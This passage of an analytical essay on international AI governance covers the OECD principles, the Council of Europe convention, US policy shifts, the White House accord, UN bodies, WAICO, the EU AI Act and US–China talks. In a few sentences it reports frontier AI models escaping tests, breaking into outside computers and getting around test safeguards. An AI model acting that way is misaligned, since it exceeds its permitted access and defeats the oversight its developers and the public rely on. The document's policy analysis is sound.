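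Zaidi and Dafoe add that the danger of AI is harder to see than that of nuclear weapons, because no AI disaster has shown it to the public the way Hiroshima showed the danger of the bomb. They also wrote in 2021 that AI was more open than nuclear technology and that the great powers were less opposed to one another than in 1946, but both differences have since narrowed.

The most troubling difference Zaidi and Dafoe find between nuclear weapons and AI is in the value of staying ahead. Once a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a cap. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there is none, Washington and Beijing would have to agree to stop while each still expected to gain from going further, which the nuclear powers seldom did.

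## AI rules made with American backing, and Washington's turn against global rules

Between 2019 and 2024 the United States helped write most of the main international agreements on AI. Its companies led the field, presidents of both parties supported the work, and its allies were keen to take part. These agreements therefore give a fair idea of what the liberal order could produce on AI while the United States was willing to lead it.

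### What governments agreed between 2019 and 2024

The earliest agreement came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In May 2019, with the first Trump administration's support, its members and six other countries adopted principles calling for fair, transparent, secure and accountable AI. A month later the G20, which includes China, accepted principles based on them.

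Agreement was easy partly because the principles were vague. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. The European Union has applied it by banning some uses of facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

In October 2023 the G7 issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, after talks that Japan began in Hiroshima. Its eleven points include testing models before release, protecting model files from theft and reporting serious incidents. Companies can publish reports through the OECD on how they follow the code, but they face no penalty if they don't.

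Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but accepted no limits. When they met in Seoul in May 2024, China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The United States also worked through the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which did not cover military uses. That November, two weeks after Trump's re-election, the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The network was probably the most practical of these projects,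 since shared tests are relatively easy to agree on.

| Agreement | Members | Legal force | Content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | OECD members and six others at first | Voluntary | Fair, transparent, secure and accountable AI | Reviews of progress |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to follow | Voluntary | Testing, security and incident reports | Companies' own reports |
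| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Voluntary | Joint study of frontier risks | None |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | All UN members | Recommendation | Safe AI and wider access to it, outside military use | None |
| Safety institute network, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary | Joint tests and research | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories, two of which have ratified | Binding once in force | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies and periodic reports |

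### The one treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists the United States among the non-member countries that helped draft the convention, along with Canada, Japan, Mexico and several others.

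More than two years later, the convention is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU ratified in May 2026 and that the United States has signed but not ratified. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council's list for November shows no further ratifications of the convention.

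No EU country has signed in its own name, so the two ratifications still needed from Council members will probably have to come from the other fourteen that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if three more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027 because of a three-month waiting period. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2024 that states are slow to ratify the Council's conventions, a serious drawback when the technology changes so fast.

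The convention would do little to restrain frontier AI even if every signatory ratified it. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU relies on its own AI Act. Letting governments choose was a compromise between the EU, which wanted companies covered, and the United States and some of its allies, which wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies.

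The convention doesn't cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. The convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

An American company might train a model that can help design a pathogen, and keep it in the laboratory while deciding what to do. Even if the United States had ratified the convention, it could choose its own measures for the company, and the research exemption would probably cover the model. If the armed forces then adopted the model, the defence exclusion would apply. The convention might help more if the model broke out of a test and entered someone else's computers, as several companies' models have done this year, because the testing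 could then have interfered with people's rights.

The parties mostly enforce the treaty themselves. Each must set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home, which could matter in countries with strong courts and regulators. Each must also report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically afterwards. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and can't impose penalties. A party can leave on roughly three months' notice.

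The convention would also be hard to strengthen. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, with no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's majority vote. China did not help draft the convention, so it could join only by invitation, with the consent of every existing party. The signatories speak in the preamble of extending cooperation to states that "share the same values". That is a reasonable basis for a human rights treaty among democracies, but a limit on frontier AI would have to include China, which doesn't share those values.

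### Weak before Washington turned

The shortage of binding rules therefore predates the second Trump administration. The United States led on AI but accepted little of the restraint that Ikenberry's bargain requires. It wrote principles, hosted meetings and paid for testing, but its companies could still build almost anything they liked, so other countries had few American commitments to lock in.

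Part of the explanation is that Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and a president who can't regulate American companies has little to offer other governments. In 2023 Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from fifteen companies, then issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order was the main compulsory federal rule on frontier developers, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted.

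The United States was not the only obstacle. Roberts and colleagues found that G7 governments, though usually regarded as like-minded, disagreed about what kinds of international rules to make. Voluntary rules also worked poorly with or without American involvement. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member. Roberts and colleagues report that by 2023 fewer than a quarter of the countries that agreed to it had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools, and the others faced no consequences.

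It may have been too early for binding rules. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that contained no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The Council of Europe's convention is also written as a framework that later agreements may supplement. But in 1985 the United States already wanted to limit a known group of chemicals. In 2024 no major government was proposing an international cap on frontier training, and experts disagreed about what such a cap should measure. A few more years of American support might have produced common tests and perhaps compulsory incident reports, but a binding limit seems less likely.

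### From reluctance to refusal

The change was public by February 2025, when about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris and the United States refused. Britain also refused, saying the statement was not clear enough about global governance and national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The statement was voluntary, so signing it would have created no legal duty, but the refusal was a sign that Washington no longer wanted even the language of cooperation on safety.

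That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, Trump had promised the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Trump evidently didn't object to international verification in principle, at least for other countries' laboratories.

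The United States has since acted less uniformly than these speeches suggest. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, but the United States joined China and more than eighty other countries in endorsing the voluntary closing declaration. The safety institute network also survived. In December 2025 its members removed "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. The American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) earlier that year, has kept testing models by agreement with their developers, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

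At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials had updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima code only a month earlier, but the leaders' texts did not mention it. G7 texts need every member's consent, so the omission does not prove an American veto. The leaders did agree on measures to protect children online, including age-appropriate chatbots and a common approach among advanced economies. Washington seems willing to coordinate on harms that worry parents, as long as the proposals do not include a regulator for frontier models.

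The United States has also kept building coalitions for other purposes. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also endorsed a statement there favouring AI growth. By contrast, the United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the UN's new dialogue on AI governance in July. In September the G20, under American chairmanship, issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with AI's promise for industry, productivity and scientific progress.

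Washington's turn against global rules did little damage to existing international law on AI, because there was so little of it, but it did more damage to the prospects for new rules. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise agreed that American engagement in any multilateral forum would improve its chances of progress.

### The partial shift of autumn 2026

At home, the administration had begun to supervise frontier AI more closely before the autumn. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing and does not make clear what the government should evaluate during those 30 days.

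According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials discussed the resulting framework with the largest AI companies at the White House in August but kept it private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of policy advocates, urged Trump to publish the framework.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check those controls, an external auditor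 should assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole system and make sure problems get fixed.

Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the accord covers models in training and tells companies to stop these models from breaking into outside systems. But it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

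The accord contained no dates, but the companies supplied some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has promised to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

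The accord is more specific than the promises of 2023, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have at least hired auditors. A well-run audit could find problems that a company has missed or would rather ignore. But the accord is still far from a binding rule. The companies have not agreed on a level of capability or danger at which they must stop. They will hire their own auditors, who report to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six signatories.

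Between the accord and the deadlines, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but that its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then promised to oppose regulation, but news organisations disagree about what kind. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same words, from White House pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) instead has "any form of globalist regulation", a version Kommersant attributes to CBS News.

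If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules at home as well as abroad, and the accord is probably about as far as he wants to go, whereas "globalist" would leave room for American law. Either way, he refused international rules that could bind his own country. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, at the same gathering, called for AI to remain under human control. The two leaders had, however, also discussed AI guardrails with each other.

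### Could a domestic regime become an international one?

American decisions at home have led to international rules before, on biological weapons and CFCs. If Congress made the accord's audits compulsory, American AI companies would have reason to want the same rules imposed on their foreign rivals, as DuPont did in the 1980s. The United States could then offer other governments a working system, with standards, trained auditors and some evidence of what the audits catch.

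The accord is a much weaker starting point than either of those precedents. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons, and DuPont expected regulations that would carry legal penalties. An AI company that abandons its audit next year may embarrass itself and annoy the White House, but it will not break any law. The firmest American rules on frontier AI are state laws, such as California's requirement to report serious incidents. The administration's legislative plan would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted the plan without replacing those laws with comparable duties, Washington would have even less to offer other countries as a model.

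Secrecy is another obstacle, though an easier one to remove. Allies can't adopt a review process they haven't read, or judge whether it treats American and foreign companies alike. Some information about dangerous capabilities has to stay secret, but the procedure, the auditors' qualifications and the general standards don't.

Allies might still accept American standards because they need American technology. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about their access to frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The episode suggests that Washington can already compel a company, whatever it calls its framework. It also gives partners reason both to comply with American rules and to look for other suppliers.

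China is the harder case because it has no comparable need to accept American terms. It would want to know what American auditors check and be able to confirm their findings, and it would expect to use its own inspectors for Chinese companies. Most plausibly, each country would supervise its own companies under rules the other can read, and the two would then negotiate what each may verify. For that, the United States would need a domestic rule that its companies cannot drop at will and a president willing to let a foreign government check their compliance.

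## AI institutions built without American leadership

As the US government turned against global rules on AI, other governments set up institutions to discuss or write them. Since August 2025 they have created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue at the United Nations, an organisation in Shanghai and a loose coalition of middle powers. The European Union has also gained the power to enforce its AI law against the largest developers. These efforts give some idea of what states can do about AI when the country with the most advanced systems objects or stays away.

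### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. Neither deals with military AI. The panel's 40 members review existing research in an annual report, and governments compare their policies at the dialogue.

In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote in the Assembly on appointing the panel's members, and voted no. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. American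 allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday. The vote shows how isolated Washington was, but it is weaker evidence of how much other governments cared, because more than seventy of the UN's 193 members did not vote and a yes vote carried no commitments.

The United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a summary by its chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, which records where views were converging but creates no obligations. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

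António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked the delegates for "red lines" as well as safety, capacity and transparency, according to the research institute IISD. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. A country with few chips and few engineers has good reason to worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. A majority at the UN might therefore not press for a limit on frontier AI, even if Washington stopped objecting.

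The panel may prove more useful than the dialogue. Its members came from an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In a preliminary report published a week before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Governments that distrust each other's experts might accept the panel's findings as a starting point for negotiations. But the panel works from existing research and has no inspectors, so it depends on what companies choose to publish about their unreleased models.

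Neither body has its own organisation. Four existing UN offices supply a joint secretariat. Two of them coordinated it for the first session: the telecommunications agency ITU, and UNESCO, which the United States is about to leave.

The Geneva meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a regulator above them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but says the Dialogue can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Realistically, it would be useful among other countries. Costa Rica suggested that by 2027 they could agree on shared terms, and on risk categories and incident reports that can be compared across countries.

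### The organisation in Shanghai

Ten days after the UN session opened, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more joined soon after. The most detailed account is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. It lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

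The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any G7 country. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and people, though their share of the population is closer to two-fifths.

The founding agreement seems to impose few obligations on its signatories. According to SESEC, it creates a decision-making council, which can admit observers and set up working groups, and a secretariat to carry out the council's decisions. The organisation is to train people, share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds general aims, such as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". Neither account mentions a limit on what members may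 build, a right of inspection or a penalty. The agreement may legally bind its members to run an organisation together, but that falls far short of a binding rule on AI.

China has been more specific about aid. At the founding conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to Caixin Global. He also promised to provide 30 countries with a Chinese weather-warning system and to work with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union to set up centres for applying AI. A thousand training places a year is not many for the whole developing world, but few other governments have made a comparable offer.

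Beijing presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and CGTN described the project as multilateralism in practice and a response to poorer countries' call to close the AI gap. Guterres attended the signing and praised China for publishing its models openly. But WAICO operates outside the UN system, and its permanent headquarters will be in Shanghai.

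Two months before the signing, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, described China's AI diplomacy as a bid for influence. They argue that a country whose standards others adopt gives its own companies an advantage, and that cheap Chinese models spread China's standards. These standards can be political. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that Chinese engagement may be more performance than substance, but think it still brings diplomatic benefits. They want Washington to take part in these bodies instead of leaving them to Beijing.

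The two accounts are compatible. The United States gained influence after 1945 by providing services that other countries wanted, and they didn't have to believe its motives were pure. WAICO so far lacks the other half of Ikenberry's bargain. China has offered training and technology, but it has not accepted a limit on its own AI companies or given other members a way to check on them. If the council adopted a safety standard that Chinese developers had to meet, and outsiders could verify compliance, the supplement would look much more serious. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or will in effect adopt Chinese standards, and it is too early to tell because the leadership and governance are still unsettled.

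### The reach of Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the strongest means of enforcement of any new AI rules that states have made without Washington. It is one jurisdiction's law, not a treaty, but it applies to any company that sells AI in a market of about 450 million people. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

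The European Commission can change that threshold without reopening the whole law, so the Act already has a version of the revision procedure that any lasting limit on AI would need.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan, were due to take effect in August 2026. That year the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready, though companies and the American government had also pressed for lighter rules. The EU did not delay the duties on the largest general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and to order a model off the European market.

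The AI Act's effect outside Europe depends on whether companies can treat Europe separately. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, explains in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that European rules spread when making two versions of a product costs a company more than applying the stricter rule everywhere. For example, if a developer tests whether a model could help someone make bioweapons before releasing it in Europe, it has also tested the same model it sells in Brazil. But labels on AI-generated images are easier to confine to Europe.

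The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offered in 2025 as a way to comply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code probably had some effect on companies' procedures, but much of it resembles what the signatories had already promised, so it is hard to know how much they would have done anyway. Companies can also keep products out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model because it found European regulators too unpredictable.

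Other governments have borrowed from the Act. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts heavier duties on riskier uses, as does a bill that Brazil's Senate passed in 2024.

Like any rule based on market access, the Act barely applies to a frontier model that an American laboratory uses only in the United States. It also exempts military uses and research done before a product goes on sale.

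### The middle-power call

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short statement on frontier AI. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards on their tests and broke into real systems. Keohane thought a sudden crisis could push states to create a regime without a hegemon, and these incidents seem to have acted as a mild crisis of that kind.

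The statement calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross a capability threshold.

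This is closer to a binding limit than anything in the UN's summary or, apparently, in WAICO's agreement, because it mentions both thresholds and verification. But it proposes no number for the threshold and no consequence for crossing it, and "explore" commits the signatories to very little.

The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the statement when it appeared. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The original 20 extended beyond Europe and included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not among them.

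France's absence is odd, because its president was close to the effort. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), reports that Støre texted Carney for support and got the reply "We're in" within ten minutes. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on a French island off Newfoundland. Støre told the Journal that he heard Trump saying the only thing that mattered was beating China.

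Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to the Journal. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, including the United States and China, and a few others. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. This has worked tolerably well for banks because every member already had regulators with power over them. The United States would find it harder to enforce standards from an AI body on the same model, because no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier developers.

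Carney hosted EU leaders in Montreal at the end of October, where they announced an "alliance for the future" and promised closer ties in security, digital matters and education (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada, European Union close Montreal summit with 'alliance for the future' pact*, 2026). Canada is also negotiating a form of associate membership of the EU (BNN Bloomberg, *Carney pursuing 'associate' EU membership*, 2026). The two sides had already signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025, partly to get strategic industries to use more AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

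All this may make Canada and Europe better partners on AI, but it falls far short of the institution envisioned in the September statement. In November, Carney was still calling the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026).

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that Britain should help advance the cooperation that other middle powers increasingly see they need. Britain's assets include a strong AI safety institute and working relations with both Washington and Beijing. However, the suggestion is harder to take seriously because Britain was not among the statement's first signatories.

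### Autonomous weapons

Most of these efforts leave out military AI. The main talks on it take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. Its members have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, many governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the parties decide by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented negotiations from starting. The United States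 preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said the existing laws of war were sufficient.

Delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties won't decide whether the text should be binding until the experts have drafted it. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called the outcome a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it wasn't a clear mandate for a treaty.

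Both reactions are reasonable. A draft will at least force governments to specify which weapons they would ban and which they would only regulate, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

Frustrated supporters could leave the forum and write their own treaty. Governments did this in 1997 with anti-personnel landmines, after the same convention had produced only a weak protocol. More than 160 countries joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia. A treaty among willing countries can change what most armies do, but it is hardest to sustain when members face an armed rival that hasn't joined.

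### Order or fragmentation?

| Effort | Mandate | Members | Money and staff | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Review research, compare policies | Open to all UN members; 163 came | Existing UN offices | None |
| WAICO | Training, access to technology, support for the UN | 37 countries | Secretariat in Shanghai, Chinese aid | No known limits on AI |
| EU AI Act | Safety and rights in the EU market | 27 countries, and any company selling there | The Commission and national regulators | Fines and removal from the market |
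| September call | Testing, incident reports, a possible institution | 20 countries and the Commission at launch | None of its own | None |
| Weapons talks | Draft text on autonomous weapons | 128 parties | Dues from the parties | None yet, and any party can block |

The memberships overlap more than talk of rival camps suggests. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the September call. Kazakhstan's president has offered to host a WAICO regional office. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica in June, after France had at first opposed it. Three months later, the president of the European Commission signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement. Brookings notes that Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica before the EU, and argues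 that middle powers fall back on a framework from Washington when they have not built their own. Many middle powers also depend on American models.

Acharya's multiplex world looks much like this. Whether it amounts to order depends partly on what the bodies are for. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare one central AI institution with many separate ones. A central body has more political weight and spares governments from sending staff to several sets of meetings, which helps small states most. A ministry with two people working on AI can't properly follow meetings in New York, Shanghai and Geneva, so the big delegations will tend to write the texts.

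Cihon and colleagues, however, warn that a central institution can be slow to set up and brittle once it exists. In the weapons talks, for example, one objection can hold up everyone. With several bodies, a state that obstructs one does not stop the others. The American vote against the UN panel had no effect on the AI Act.

They also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide participation, and the institutions in the table mostly fit it. The UN dialogue attracted 163 countries and binds none of them, while the AI Act has penalties and covers 27. The EU's institutions explain the Act's strictness more than its small size does. Its members had spent decades building a common market, courts and a commission that can fine companies, and no other group in the table has anything similar. A new coalition of 27 countries could not copy the Act just by being the same size.

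Separate institutions also allow forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. This can be useful, as it was with landmines, but it could also lead countries that want AI without safety conditions to seek it from Shanghai. So far the three states in both WAICO and the September call have not had to choose between them, because neither group requires much of its members. They would have to choose if one group demanded independent tests of a model that the other was distributing.

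Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist and advised watching whether the separate bodies organise themselves. Roberts and colleagues reached a similar view and recommended that governments strengthen the weak network of existing institutions and the links between them.

There are some signs that new AI initiatives could work with existing ones. The September statement aims to build on existing international mechanisms, WAICO's priorities include support for the UN, and the "Dialogue of Dialogues" would connect existing initiatives. But Chatham House warns that even this effort could cause more fragmentation if handled badly.

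"Fragmentation" somewhat overstates the problem for now, because it implies rival bodies with rules that conflict or don't connect, and most of these bodies have no rules yet. The arrangement looks adequate for incident reports and shared test methods, but not for a limit on frontier training. Closer links among the existing members would do little to bring about such a limit, because the United States is outside WAICO and the September call and opposes the UN effort, and China has accepted no limit in any of them.

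In a March report on the deadlock, Chatham House (2026) went further and called coordination close to impossible under the present political economy of AI. It advised governments and companies to prepare for a crisis and plan how to use it to reach an agreement. The advice is sensible, but an AI disaster could also lead governments to blame each other and compete harder.

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use the position to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but adds that it needs both countries' support. Because the G20 has no permanent secretariat, Britain can arrange the meeting and propose a text. But the group works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would each have to agree to it.

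## US–China bargaining and American control of chips and models

Any G20 text on AI needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so the two governments may find it easier to deal with each other directly, as they have done on and off since 2023. A bargain between them would cover the home states of nearly all frontier developers. The United States can also impose some rules without anyone's agreement, because American companies design the best AI chips and train the strongest models, and the government can decide who gets them.

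### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but issued no joint statement. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House summary, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary contained the same point. The two governments recorded this understanding only in separate press statements and signed no agreement. A month later Congress put a similar policy into the annual defence act.

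The United States and China could easily promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Each side therefore has reason to keep its word even if it doubts the other's, which matters because neither can inspect the software in the other's command system. The promise doesn't cover AI that interprets radar and satellite data before a leader decides. A president with ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning would still control the decision, but might have little basis for rejecting the warning.

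Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former officials say such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China presumably learns something about American ones too, so both sides have a reason to attend even if they agree on nothing.

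### The September agreements

On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The arrangement gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but it also means AI is discussed alongside tariffs and coal purchases, and either side may be tempted to make concessions on one in exchange for gains on another.

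After Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later, the two governments published separate accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat one government's account as proof of what both accepted.

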